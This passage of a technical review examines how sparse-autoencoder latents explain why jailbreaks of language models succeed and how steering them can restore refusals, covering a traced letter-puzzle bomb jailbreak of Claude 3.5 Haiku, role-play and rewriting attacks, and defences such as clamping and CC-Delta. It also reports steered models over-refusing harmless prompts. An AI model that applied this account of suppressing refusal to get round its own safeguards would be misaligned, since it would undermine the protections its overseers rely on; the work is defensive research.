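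The SAEs of Marks and colleagues left 1–15% of the variance unexplained, and removing this unexplained part, the error, from the residual stream severely disrupted the model. Templeton and colleagues reported only that their SAEs explained at least 65% of the variance. Adding the error back keeps the test fair, but what the error contains remains unexplained.

### Necessity, sufficiency and controls

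An engineer can test whether a latent causes a failure by ablating it in a run that fails or activating it in a run that goes well. If ablating the latent stops the failure, it was necessary for the failure on the prompts tested. If activating it produces the failure, it is sufficient on those prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither result implies the other.

Ablating a latent and activating it can give different results. Suppose a chatbot flatters a user only when latents P and Q are both active. Ablating either one stops the flattery, but activating P alone does not cause it. Now suppose that either latent is enough. Activating P alone causes flattery, but ablating P changes nothing when Q is also active, so an engineer who only ablated the latents one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither causes the flattery. Models do contain backups of this kind. When researchers disable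 an attention head, another sometimes takes over part of its job.

Testing latents in groups can reveal that one compensates for the loss of another. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen suppressed three latents related to philosophy, AI disclaimers and wonder in a small Qwen model. Suppressing any one of them left recipes and instructions for changing a tyre intact, but suppressing all three at the same setting turned them into sentence skeletons full of placeholder words. However, suppressing all three also changed the model's activations about 1.9 times as much as suppressing one, and a large enough change in any direction might break the model.

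They therefore compared suppressing the group with editing along 50 random directions, adjusting the strength so that each edit distorted the activation by the same amount. Placeholder text appeared in 7 of 72 answers when they suppressed the group and in 6 of 2,400 with the random directions, which supports their view that these particular directions matter. However, the random edits reduced the variety of the model's vocabulary by about a third. An engineer who compared a steered model only with an untouched one might wrongly attribute that kind of damage to the latent.

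Besides random directions, researchers can use random latents as a control, to measure how much of an effect would come from steering with any latent. Ferrando and colleagues found that adding their latent for unknown entities made the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 chat model decline almost every question about an unknown entity, and that removing the latent's direction from the weights greatly reduced refusals. For comparison, they steered with ten random latents at the same layer and strength.

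In ablation experiments, other latents that were active on the same tokens with similar strength are a fairer control than random latents. A random latent is inactive on nearly every token, so ablating it usually does nothing, and almost any active latent will look important by comparison.

The engineer also has to check that the model still writes sensibly, because a model that produces gibberish will also stop being sycophantic. Standard checks may not be enough. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found settings at which detectors for repeated or very short text flagged no problems, even though vocabulary diversity had fallen to a third of normal.

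A latent can pass all of these tests and still not be specific to the failure. Dupre la Tour and Mossing's "provocative" latent had the highest attribution for undesirable validation of users' beliefs, and steering with it increased that behaviour by 40%, more than any other latent they tried. It also had the highest attribution for the broad misalignment that followed training on bad health information, and steering with it increased that misalignment by 53%. Both effects were far from obvious from the texts that activate the latent, and an engineer who tested it only on validation of users' beliefs would have missed its effect on misalignment.

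## What features show about why jailbreaks work

When a model refuses a plain request but complies with a disguised version, the failure occurs between processing the request and generating the first words of the answer. The model may not detect that the disguised request is harmful, or it may detect the harm and still not refuse. It may also begin to comply before it detects the harm, and then continue.

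Here, a model "registers" harm only in the sense that latents which normally fire on harmful requests are active. Each explanation predicts a different pattern of active latents and a different way to restore the refusal.

| Explanation | Harm latents | Refusal latents | What should restore refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm not registered | weak throughout | weak throughout | activating harm latents |
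| Harm registered, no refusal | active before the answer begins | weak before the answer begins | activating refusal latents; more harm activation should do little |
| Compliance begins first | weak at first, active partway through the answer | weak at first, perhaps active later | activating harm latents earlier |

These predictions only make sense if models represent harm and refusal separately, and there is evidence that they do. According to *SpecCloak* (2026), Zhao and colleagues showed that some jailbreaks suppress refusal even though measurements show that the model still represents the request as harmful. *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2026) cites a 2023 experiment in which the model still represented the request as harmful in 90% of successful jailbreaks, so a failure to represent harm can't fully explain why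 jailbreaks work.

### A jailbreak traced in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In 2025, Anthropic researchers used attribution graphs to trace one partly successful jailbreak of Claude 3.5 Haiku token by token. They first examined a direct request for instructions to make a bomb, which the model refused. Latents for bombs, together with the word "make", activated latents for making a bomb. These activated latents for dangerous requests and then latents for harmful requests in general, which made the model more likely to begin with "I", as its refusals usually do.

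The jailbreak hid the word "bomb" in a letter puzzle. The model solved the puzzle, wrote the word, began to give instructions, and refused only in its next sentence. The graph suggests that the model wrote the word without first working out the topic. Latents for the separate letters each pushed the output towards the right spelling, and nothing combined them into the concept of a bomb. The model also gave misspellings a probability of about 10%, which is consistent with assembling the word from parts.

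The model could have refused once the word appeared, but it didn't. The researchers found two latents, plausibly related to harm or refusal, that were active on the word at about 30% and 10% of their strength on the direct request. Latents for bombs and for a how-to request were also active, but the latents for *making* a bomb were not. The researchers guessed that the model's attention had failed to combine the bomb with the how-to request.

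They tested this guess by activating one of the making-a-bomb latents on the decoded word. This activated latents for harmful requests, and the model could refuse immediately. Activating latents that respond to bombs more generally never made refusal the most likely response, and at best raised its probability from almost nothing to 6%. This difference is the best evidence in the case, although the successful intervention activated the latent ten times as strongly as it later activated on its own.

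The model's next words restated the request, which raised the making-a-bomb latents to about 80% of their strength on the direct request. By then the model had started answering. It had only about a 5% chance of breaking off to refuse, and it usually continued to the end of the sentence. Latents for the start of a new sentence then combined with the harmful-request latents to promote "However", which began the refusal.

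The researchers clamped the new-sentence latents to zero to test their role. The model mostly dropped "However" and refused directly when the attention patterns were frozen, but it kept complying when they could change. These latents therefore seem to matter for refusal, but largely through changes in attention that the graph doesn't show.

Different explanations therefore fit different tokens of the same answer. The model had not yet represented the harm when it wrote the decoded word. A few words later it mostly had, but it continued anyway. The graph could not show why the refusal latents stayed inactive on the decoded word, which was the most important point.

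### From one refusal direction to a network of latents

Explaining why refusal latents stay inactive requires knowing how models produce refusals, which at first seemed simple. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found one direction in each chat model's activations that was both necessary and sufficient for refusal in their tests. The models normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions, but disabling the direction stopped most of these refusals. Strengthening it made the models refuse harmless instructions. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that attacks which append an optimised string to the prompt suppress a direction of this kind and redirect the attention of the components that feed it.

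A single direction that controls refusal may still be the sum of several things. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal and non-compliance, such as declining to help with a crime, asking for missing information, and pointing out that the model has no body. The cosine similarity between these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated.

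The directions also differed in how much each one contributed to refusal. In Gemma 2, disabling any one of them ended refusals for at most 14% of the harmful prompts the model had refused, while disabling a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds did so for 81%. In a Qwen model, however, disabling one of the separate directions ended refusals for 74%.

SAEs helped explain why such different directions had a common effect. Joad and colleagues looked at the latents active just before the answer began. A small core of latents recurred across the 11 kinds, while a larger number were specific to particular topics or styles of refusal. Strengthening any of the 11 directions made the model refuse more prompts, both harmful and harmless, presumably because all the directions draw on the core. The more specific latents mostly affected how the model worded the refusal.

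Another complication is redundancy. In *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025) used 861 harmful prompts to search for sets of latents that the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 chat models need in order to refuse. Ablating these sets made Llama comply with 70% of the prompts and Gemma with 33%. Ablating the same number of random active latents made Llama comply with no prompts and Gemma with five prompts, so the effect depended on which latents were ablated.

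They weren't especially small, however. Across all prompts, the search returned 110 different latents for Llama and 2,538 for Gemma, but 77 of Llama's and 1,656 of Gemma's were inactive on prompts for which the search had selected them. Ablating an inactive latent should do nothing, yet when the researchers left these latents out, the number of prompts on which the model complied fell from roughly 600 to 372 for Llama and from roughly 280 to 103 for Gemma.

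Prakash and colleagues conclude that some latents, which they call "hydra" features, are backups that switch on only when others are removed. If they are right, a latent that supports refusal could show no difference between a refused prompt and a jailbroken one.

This reading calls for caution because about 74% of Llama's redundant latents activated on chat-format tokens, and nearly all of those fired on the marker that opens the text. The model processes that marker before it reads any of the request, so a latent that fires there can't be responding to harm in the request and may be a side effect of the ablation. On the other hand, clamping the redundant latents to high values on Gemma's opening marker made the model describe meditation as dangerous, and at higher values refuse to discuss it. The same test on Llama produced little more than stray uses of the word "no".

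The labels of the latents in the sets were inconclusive. Most were about programming or punctuation, and only a minority were about harm or violence. When Prakash and colleagues sorted Llama's latents into types of harm by the prompts that activated them, human annotators who read the latents' labels and top examples agreed only 13% of the time. Aswal and Hudelot (2025) had a related problem in *LLMSymGuard*, where each of 134 meaningful latents in a small Llama model fired strongly on several categories of harmful prompt.

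### Latents that jailbreaks suppress

The search for refusal latents used plain harmful prompts, so it shows what refusal depends on but not what an attack changes. Studies that compare plain prompts with jailbroken ones mostly find that the attacks reduce refusal-related activity. *JailbreakLens* (2024) reports this for five models and seven kinds of attack, along with a rise in activity that favours an affirmative answer. In *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, many of the latents the method selected were weaker in the jailbroken version of a request than in the original. One of them seemed to be about musicians, but its examples included many references to danger and harm.

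A latent can be weak because nothing in the prompt activates it, or because other latents suppress it. For example, suppose some latents raise a refusal latent's score by 9, others lower it by 6, and its threshold is 4. The final score is 3, so the latent is inactive. It looks the same as a latent unrelated to the prompt, although it would have activated without the suppression.

Swain and Dutta (2026), in *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations*, try to find these suppressed latents with a score that multiplies three quantities:

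CAP = z(drive) × z(suppression) × criticality.

Drive measures how well the residual stream matches the latent's encoder direction. Suppression is the total negative influence from active latents, calculated as in an attribution graph. Both are z-scores, or standard deviations above or below the average for the candidate latents. Criticality is the share of refused prompts on which the model complies when only that latent is ablated. The researchers intend the score to be high only when all three quantities are high. The formula doesn't quite guarantee this, because a latent that is below average on both drive and suppression also gets a positive score.

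They applied the method to transcoder latents in five Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using about 86,000 prompts. For each model, they picked 50 latents that fired more on refused prompts than on benign ones. Between 78% and 100% of these latents, depending on the model, turned a statistically significant share of refusals into compliance when ablated individually. Ablating the most influential latent had this effect on 82.5% of the prompts tested, but only prompts where it was active were tested, and a typical latent will have a smaller effect.

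Swain and Dutta then used an attack in which another language model keeps rewriting a refused request until it succeeds. The attack increased suppression of the highest-scoring latents by a factor of 2 to 4, and their activation fell by as much as 80%. Rewriting a prompt changes many things at once, so Swain and Dutta also strengthened the suppressing latents without changing the refused prompt. The safety latents weakened, and the model complied more often with related harmful requests. Strengthening random latents had no such effect. This is good evidence that suppression can cause a jailbreak, and it addresses the question the Haiku graph left open.

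It doesn't say whether the model had registered the harm. A latent counts as safety-critical if refusal depends on it, which could be true of a latent for harm or a latent for refusing. *HARC* (2026) separates the two by tracking one direction for harmfulness and another for refusal, first in the prompt and then during the answer. The results differ by type of attack:

| Type of attack | Harmfulness in the prompt | Refusal in the prompt | During the answer |
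|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | intact | suppressed | both recover strongly |
| Automated rewriting | suppressed | active | both recover strongly |
| Request disguised as code | suppressed | suppressed | moderate activity |

In the role-play attack, the model clearly represents the harm but doesn't refuse. The other two attacks look more like failures to represent the harm. Role-play and rewriting also fit the idea that compliance begins first, since the harm and refusal signals return once the model is already answering, too late to stop the answer.

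The single-direction account does not easily explain the rewriting attack, because the refusal direction was active before the answer and the model complied anyway. Swain and Dutta used the same type of attack, so some of the latents they saw weakening may have been tracking harm.

An attack could also succeed by activating latents that make the model's answers more harmful. In *From Concept-Aligned Tokens to Vulnerable Features*, Das, Chadha and colleagues (2026) looked for groups of such latents in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. For 265 prompts in 14 categories of harm, they found the words most closely related to the harmful content, collected latents that were active on those words, and amplified a few at a time. A language model graded the answers for harmfulness from 1 to 5. Of 10,306 answers, 17.4% scored higher than the model's normal answer to the same prompt. When the researchers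 amplified the same latents on harmless rewrites of the prompts, 6.0% of answers scored higher.

This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because a harmless prompt gives the model less opportunity to say something harmful, so there would likely be a gap even if the choice of latents made no difference. Testing random latents on the original prompts would have been a more informative control. In a manual check, one effective group had labels about weather forecasts, graphics code and mathematical scales. An automated attack aimed at one fixed layer produced 26 answers with the highest harmfulness score, while the selected groups produced 17, but the attack covered all 265 prompts and the groups covered fewer. The effects were also small in the 9-billion-parameter model. Das and colleagues show that amplifying latents can make answers more harmful, but not that real jailbreaks work this way.

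### Explaining one jailbreak at a time

If attacks differ this much, an average over many of them may describe none of them well. Kumar and Ahuja therefore explain each jailbreak separately. Their method, LOCA, takes a plain request that the model refused and a successful jailbreak for the same request. It looks for the fewest changes to the jailbreak's activations that make the model refuse.

The method compares the model's probabilities for the first token of the answer in the two runs, using KL divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. For each token i of the jailbreak and each latent direction v, it estimates the effect of copying that component from the plain request:

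change in KL ≈ (∇KL · v) × ((h_plain − h_jailbreak) · v),

where h_plain and h_jailbreak are the activations at matching tokens. This is attribution again, with KL divergence as the metric. LOCA makes the most helpful change, recalculates every estimate, and repeats this up to 20 times. The recalculation matters because one change can alter the effect of the next.

Kumar and Ahuja drew on 10,800 attacks of 35 types and kept the pairs in which the plain request failed and the jailbreak worked.

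| Chat model | Eligible pairs | Where refusal generally returned | Average number of changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 225 | from layer 7 | 6–8 |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 438 | from layer 36 | 9 |
| Gemma 2, 2B | 334 | layer 10 | 12 |
| Qwen3, 8B | 222 | layer 22 | 10 |

At some layers of Llama and Gemma 3, LOCA restored the refusal's first token in 100% of jailbreaks. Two earlier methods often failed even after 20 changes. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models* (Yeo, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) introduced one of them, after using SAEs to find refusal latents in two chat models and confirming by intervention that these affected the models' answers. Both earlier methods average their estimates over all the tokens and choose every latent at once. LOCA does neither, and removing these two improvements made it worse.

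In one example, a role-play attack got Llama to help with obtaining illegal firearms. LOCA restored the refusal with two changes at layer 11. It strengthened a latent for harmful requests at the token that introduces the assistant's turn, and weakened a latent for coding requests at a punctuation mark. Kumar and Ahuja infer that the attack suppressed the model's response to harm and made the request resemble a harmless programming task.

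At layer 3, the same jailbreak took five changes, and they made much less sense. Most of them weakened latents for generic or harmless text, including one that fires on full stops in descriptions of chemical companies. The last change strengthened a latent for harmless questions, which should make a refusal less likely. Kumar and Ahuja suspect they misread that latent, and say interpreting early layers is slow and error-prone.

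The 100% figure also needs qualification, because a refusal counts as restored if the first token matches. A model can begin with the same word whether it goes on to refuse or comply, as happened in 10% of the Llama pairs. When the researchers graded whole answers for 50 Llama jailbreaks, LOCA again stopped more of them than the earlier methods did.

Matching the tokens of the two requests at random worked about as well as matching them in order. Kumar and Ahuja guess that most tokens in the plain request carry the same safety information. If so, LOCA may be copying over a general signal that the request is unsafe, and the exact words it changes may reveal little about how the attack worked. LOCA also copies components along a latent's direction whether or not the latent was active. A short list of changes that restores refusal is one way to undo a jailbreak, and other lists might work too.

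### Whether an explanation carries over to other attacks

An explanation can stop applying after even a small change to the prompt. Chen and Lindsey (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, studied a variant of the Haiku jailbreak that spelled the dangerous word as separate letters, which the model refused. They had expected this variant to fall between the direct request and the successful jailbreak. Its graph at first looked like the one for the direct request, with latents for bombs leading to latents for harmful requests. But they did not find the latents specifically for making a bomb, which had seemed essential to refusal in the original case.

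That absence suggested that the model might be ignoring what the user wanted to do with the bomb, in which case it should also refuse a harmless version of the request. When asked how to *detect* a bomb, it did refuse, replying as if the user had asked how to create one. Further tests showed that the model was more likely to refuse a question with the odd spelling than one spelled normally. Chen and Lindsey could not find the cause, because the paths into the harmful-request latents led back mostly to reconstruction errors. They speculate that the spelling resembles jailbreaks that the model learned to refuse in training, but they found no latent to support this.

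Their labels for some latents also depended on the texts available. A few latents looked specific to bomb-making in one dataset, but one of them fired just as strongly on usernames and emoji.

In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery computed a steering vector from one class of jailbreaks and found that it also made jailbreaks from other classes less successful, even when their wording was quite different. They suggest that diverse jailbreaks may exploit a common internal mechanism.

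Both findings can be true, because attacks may disrupt different early steps, such as recognising a disguised word or treating a story as a real request, and still depend on the same later step, where the model complies instead of refusing. A vector that acts on the later step would work against many attacks without showing which early step each one disrupted. A latent found in one jailbreak may therefore help engineers defend against others, even if the explanation for that jailbreak doesn't apply to them. LOCA can't show how often that happens, since it fits a new set of changes to every jailbreak.

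## Steering features to stop jailbreaks

If many jailbreaks succeed because refusal latents stay inactive, an engineer could try forcing those latents to activate. This doesn't change the model's weights, and the engineer can adjust its strength or turn it off at any time. One research group tried this by clamping a single latent and badly damaged the model, while another shifted many latents by small amounts and reported a practical defence.

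### Clamping one latent in Phi-3 Mini

In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) studied Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft chat model that already had extensive safety training. They trained an SAE with 24,576 latents on the residual stream after the sixth layer, where the training loss was far lower than at the other layers they tried. To find refusal latents, they asked the model for a manual for making a Molotov cocktail and listed the 52 latents that fired on at least two tokens of its refusal.

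They clamped each of these latents to 12 in turn and ran the model on 250 prompts from WildGuard, a benchmark of harmful and harmless prompts that includes many role-plays and hypothetical scenarios. Latent 22373 increased refusals the most, and they used it in their main experiments. The 250 prompts came from the same test set as the final evaluation, so the WildGuard results may be slightly inflated.

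| Setting | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | Success of multi-turn attacks | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 58.33% | 6.03% | 55.92% | 68.80% | 82.50% |
| System prompt | 69.50% | 18.10% | 29.36% | 68.00% | 83.50% |
| Latent clamped to 10 | 90.65% | 40.63% | 42.74% | 58.62% | 69.98% |
| Latent clamped to 12 | 96.02% | 68.36% | 32.58% | 35.98% | 35.56% |

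The refusal rates are for WildGuard. The multi-turn attacks begin with innocent questions and gradually become harmful. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, and GSM8K is a set of school maths problems.

Clamping the latent to 12 made the model refuse nearly every harmful prompt, but also more than two thirds of the harmless ones. Its MMLU score fell most of the way to the 25% it would get by guessing. Even a clamp value of 10 increased refusals of harmless prompts slightly more than refusals of harmful ones.

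The system prompt told the model to be responsible and to stop engaging with users who kept pushing. It barely lowered scores on the two benchmarks and stopped more of the multi-turn attacks than either clamp did, but it was much less effective against single harmful prompts. On XSTest, which includes harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as "How can I kill a Python process?", it raised refusals of harmless prompts from 21.6% to 55.2%, compared with 45.6% for the higher clamp.

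### Why clamping damaged the model

The steered model got more benchmark questions wrong, and on MMLU it chose answer C far more often than any other. O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals in its answers, so over-refusal doesn't explain the lower scores. Running the model on the SAE's reconstruction without steering lowered MMLU by only about 2 points, so imperfect reconstruction wasn't the main cause either.

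They also clamped a latent that makes the model write about Western philosophy. This hurt benchmark scores too, in some cases more than the refusal latent did, and the model generated the false claim that Alan Turing created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. They concluded that the damage comes from feature steering in general rather than from a conflict between safety and capability. One control latent is limited evidence for that, but it makes it hard to attribute the damage to refusal alone.

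Part of the reason may be that clamping raises the latent to a fixed value, however active it already is. Clamping to 12 adds 3 units if the latent is already at 9, but all 12 if it is inactive. The method therefore changes the model's activations most on text that has nothing to do with refusal.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried multiplying the latent's own score instead of setting it to a fixed value, but this did not solve the problem. With a factor of 500, MMLU accuracy fell to 1.80% and the model refused 74% of XSTest's harmless prompts. The latent evidently has small scores on ordinary questions too, and enlarging them is enough to disrupt the model.

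The damage to the model's other abilities depends heavily on steering strength. In Llama 3.1 8B, clamping the better of two refusal latents to 1.5 raised refusals of harmful WildGuard prompts from 59.81% to 72.81%, and of harmless ones from 3.07% to 6.88%. MMLU accuracy fell by about 2 points and GSM8K accuracy rose slightly. Clamping the latent to 2.5 raised refusals of harmful prompts to 79.97%, but reduced GSM8K accuracy to 60.65%, from 78.85% without steering. At 3, GSM8K accuracy was 7.05%.

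Over-refusal also appeared in newer models. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a similar method to find refusal latents in two Qwen3 chat models. They then added one latent's direction to the activations to make the models refuse any request, harmful or not. In the 4-billion-parameter model, refusals of harmful WildGuard prompts rose from 40.5% to 54.9%, and refusals of harmless ones rose from 4.4% to 30.7%.

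Refusals of harmful prompts peaked at moderate steering strengths and fell to nearly zero at higher ones. Steering with a random latent also nearly eliminated refusals, so steering strongly with the wrong latent can make a model less safe. He et al. counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "As an AI". They didn't report knowledge or maths scores for the steered models, so their results don't show how much capability the models lost.

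Steering can reduce harmful answers without increasing refusals. In *REINS*, Ding, Xu and colleagues (2026) wrote 900 harmful requests with plausible cover stories, such as money laundering presented as crowdfunding for an indie film. They adapted O'Brien and colleagues' method to a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 base model. Harmful answers fell from 90.3% to 65.0%, but explicit refusals also fell, from 3.7% to 2.3%, and 19.0% of the outputs were degenerate text. This was a hard test for the method because a base model has little refusal behaviour to amplify.

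Ding and colleagues did better by combining two interventions. They first ran the model without steering and used attribution to find the latents that supported the start of its harmful answer. In a second run, they set those latents to zero and strengthened refusal latents for the first part of the answer. Harmful answers fell to 26.3% and explicit refusals rose to 63.7%. Zeroing the harmful latents alone mostly produced safe answers that weren't refusals, while strengthening the refusal latents alone left many harmful answers. They had refined the prompts against the same 4-billion-parameter model, but the method also beat earlier SAE methods on three outside benchmarks.

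### Steering only when a prompt looks harmful

Much of the damage from steering occurs on harmless prompts, so an obvious improvement is not to steer on them. O'Brien and colleagues tried this by using a classifier to label each prompt as safe or unsafe and clamping the latent to 12 only on those labelled unsafe.

| Steering | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
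| Never | 58.33% | 6.03% | 68.80% | 82.50% |
| Always | 96.02% | 68.36% | 35.98% | 35.56% |
| When the classifier fires | 85.90% | 9.10% | 66.19% | 84.69% |

This removed most of the damage and kept most of the benefit. The remaining gap in refusals came from harmful prompts the classifier missed.

The SAE's benefit is less clear here. The classifier was a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model, larger than Phi-3 Mini itself, and an operator could return a standard refusal whenever it flags a prompt. Steering would be more useful for a graded response. O'Brien and colleagues suggest using it on borderline prompts, where the classifier is uncertain, but their experiment used only a yes-or-no signal. WildGuard's creators also built the classifier, so it may do worse on other kinds of prompt.

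The SAE can also be used to decide when to steer. Ding and colleagues averaged the latents over a prompt and steered only when the result matched the average difference between harmful and harmless prompts closely enough to pass a threshold. Compared with constant steering, this cut their measure of unintended changes to other outputs from 26.4% to 0.1%. It also raised the score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, from 45.4% to 49.9%, close to the 50.0% scored without steering. Harmful answers rose only slightly, from 26.3% to 26.7%.

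Conditional steering doesn't require an SAE. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes several methods that use ordinary activations, including one that adjusts the steering strength for each prompt and one that uses a probe to decide when to steer. The method in *GAPS* (Haider, 2026) treats each number in the activation separately and changes it only when its current value fits the unwanted behaviour better than the desired one.

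All of these methods depend on the condition classifying requests correctly. *AlphaSteer* (2025) reports that one conditional method, CAST, failed on every maths problem in a test because it had classified them as malicious. For jailbreaks, the more serious mistake is classifying a harmful request as harmless, because the defence then stays off. Some attacks can cause this mistake by making the model's internal representation of a request look less harmful.

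### How CC-Delta chooses its latents

The second group, Yannick Assogba and colleagues at Apple and ETH Zurich, steers on every prompt but chooses the latents differently. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* presents their method, CC-Delta, which looks for latents that change when a jailbreak surrounds a harmful request, rather than latents that fire during a refusal.

They begin with wrapper attacks, which leave the request intact and put other text around it, such as instructions to play an evil character. The request's tokens then appear in both the plain prompt and the jailbreak. For each pair i, CC-Delta averages the latents over those tokens in each version and subtracts:

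d⁽ⁱ⁾ = (average latents in the plain request) − (average latents on the same tokens in the jailbreak).

Because the words are the same, any difference in their activations must come from their context. The comparison misses the effect of text after the request, since activations don't depend on later tokens.

Assogba and colleagues next look for latents that change consistently. They drop any latent that differs in more than 95% of pairs, since it probably tracks the jailbreaks' formatting. They test the rest with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which excludes zeros, ranks the remaining differences by absolute size, and compares the ranks of the positive differences with those of the negative ones. For example, if a latent's differences were 5, 3, 2 and −1, the positive ranks would add up to 9 and the negative ranks to 1. An extreme value can only take the top rank, so it can't dominate the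 result. They run the test in both directions and apply the Benjamini-Hochberg correction at 5%.

They rank the surviving latents by

Rᵢ = |median of dᵢ| / (standard deviation of dᵢ + ε),

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A latent that changes in fewer than half of the pairs has a median of zero, so the ranking favours latents that respond to many kinds of request. The engineer keeps the top n latents and shifts each one by its average difference Δᵢ, multiplied by a chosen strength α. This moves the latents back towards their values in the plain request.

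Half of the 808 harmful requests were held out for testing. Combining the other half with five wrapper attacks gave 2,020 training pairs. The method trains only on prompts, so nobody has to generate harmful answers.

### Why the edit is a single vector

CC-Delta encodes an activation with the SAE, shifts some latents, decodes the result and adds back the reconstruction error. This is equivalent to adding one fixed vector to the activation, so the SAE isn't needed when the model runs.

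Let s be the list of shifts, with sᵢ = αΔᵢ for the selected latents and zero for all others. The new latents are f(x) + s, and the reconstruction error is

e = x − W_dec f(x) − b_dec.

The steered activation is therefore

x′ = W_dec(f(x) + s) + b_dec + e
= W_dec f(x) + W_dec s + b_dec + x − W_dec f(x) − b_dec
= x + W_dec s.

The terms containing f(x) cancel, and so do the biases. What remains is

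x′ = x + v, where v = α × (sum of Δᵢdᵢ over the selected latents),

and dᵢ is now the direction of latent i. Since v doesn't depend on x, the engineer can calculate it once and discard the SAE.

For an invented example, suppose α is 1 and the method selects two latents, one with direction (0, 1) and shift 2, the other with direction (0.6, −0.8) and shift −1. Then v = (0, 2) + (−0.6, 0.8) = (−0.6, 2.8). An activation of (3, 0.5) becomes (2.4, 3.3), and the method adds the same v to every other activation, whatever the text is about.

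Assogba and colleagues confirmed that running the SAE and adding the vector give the same result, apart from tiny rounding errors. Running the SAE took 13 to 29 times as long.

The SAE's role is therefore to determine the vector's direction. Contrastive activation addition (CAA), a common method that doesn't use an SAE, also adds a fixed vector, the difference between the average activations on two sets of prompts. An SAE can split such a difference into a contribution Δᵢdᵢ from each latent plus a leftover from reconstruction errors. CC-Delta keeps only the contributions that pass its tests. Where the latent is inactive, O'Brien and colleagues' clamp also adds a fixed vector, so it differs from CC-Delta mainly in the vector's direction and length.

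In experiments on Llama 3.1 8B, Assogba and colleagues found that the trade-off between safety and performance got worse when they either compared all the tokens in each prompt instead of only the matching ones, or ranked latents only by the size of the difference, without statistical tests. With both changes, which make the method much like CAA, the model became safe but nearly useless. Giving CAA the matching tokens didn't help, because its safety score then stopped improving with more steering. These results suggest that both the SAE and the matching matter, though the experiments covered only one model.

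### What CC-Delta gains and what it costs

Assogba and colleagues tested four chat models, steering near the middle of each. Their safety score is 100 minus the average harmfulness of the answers as a percentage. They measured performance with MMLU, the fluency of the model's answers, and IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions. The table gives the highest safety score they reached without lowering any of these three measures by more than 10 points. The reminder, a short instruction before the prompt asking the model to behave responsibly, is an exception because it has no strength to adjust.

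| Model | Safety, no defence | Reminder | CAA | CC-Delta | IFEval, before and after CC-Delta | MMLU, before and after CC-Delta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2B | 53.9 | 60.1 | 60.4 | 63.3 | 65.7 → 56.4 | 56.8 → 55.8 |
| Gemma 2, 9B | 56.2 | 63.8 | 70.1 | 70.5 | 81.1 → 71.9 | 72.3 → 69.6 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 67.5 | 77.3 | 67.4 | 74.1 | 84.5 → 77.7 | 68.2 → 67.4 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7B | 53.3 | 64.1 | 57.3 | 70.4 | 80.2 → 72.8 | 74.3 → 73.7 |

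CC-Delta beat CAA on all four models, though only narrowly on the larger Gemma. The reminder had almost no downside and worked better than CC-Delta on Llama. On Qwen, fine-tuning the model to resist disturbances to its activations gave a safety score of 79.5, higher than CC-Delta's, and a smaller loss on IFEval.

The main side effect was worse instruction following. Across settings, IFEval scores fell roughly in line with the rise in safety. This makes some sense, since many jailbreaks are instructions to stay in character or use a certain format, and a model that stops following them may also stop following legitimate ones. Over-refusal was a smaller problem. On a benchmark of harmless prompts that tend to trigger refusals, the share of prompts the models answered fell more slowly than IFEval scores as safety rose.

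Stronger steering can raise safety to about 99 on every model, but fluency then falls to between 0 and 20 out of 100. Llama still scored 64.4 on MMLU when its fluency was 0.0, so an engineer who checked only MMLU would miss the problem.

CC-Delta also worked on attacks that were not used to select the latents. These were a wrapper that hides the request in a JSON dataset and six attacks that rewrite it, for example by adding false claims of authority. CC-Delta beat CAA on these attacks in all four models.

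A harder test was PAIR, in which another language model rewrites the request up to twenty times based on the target's answers. This table shows the safety scores on the same scale, under two limits on how much performance could fall.

| Model | No defence | CC-Delta, 10-point limit | CC-Delta, 25-point limit | CAA, 25-point limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2B | 22.0 | 29.6 | 67.5 | 48.4 |
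| Gemma 2, 9B | 19.4 | 25.2 | 34.1 | 22.4 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 17.3 | 32.0 | 66.7 | 18.3 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7B | 17.3 | 36.4 | 62.9 | 27.5 |

CC-Delta was clearly better than CAA, but at the stricter limit all four models remained unsafe. OpenAI's moderation service, which filters text without changing the model, scored about 36 to 43 against PAIR, higher than CC-Delta at the 10-point limit on every model. However, the comparison favours the filter because Assogba and colleagues gave it the undefended model's performance scores and didn't count the harmless requests it would block. They see the two defences as complementary.

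### Why the two attempts came out differently

Assogba and colleagues suggest that earlier SAE steering did poorly because it used only a handful of latents and may have relied too much on the latents' labels. The number of latents may well matter, since CC-Delta often needed tens to hundreds. But reliance on labels can't explain O'Brien and colleagues' result, because they chose their latent by clamping candidates and counting refusals.

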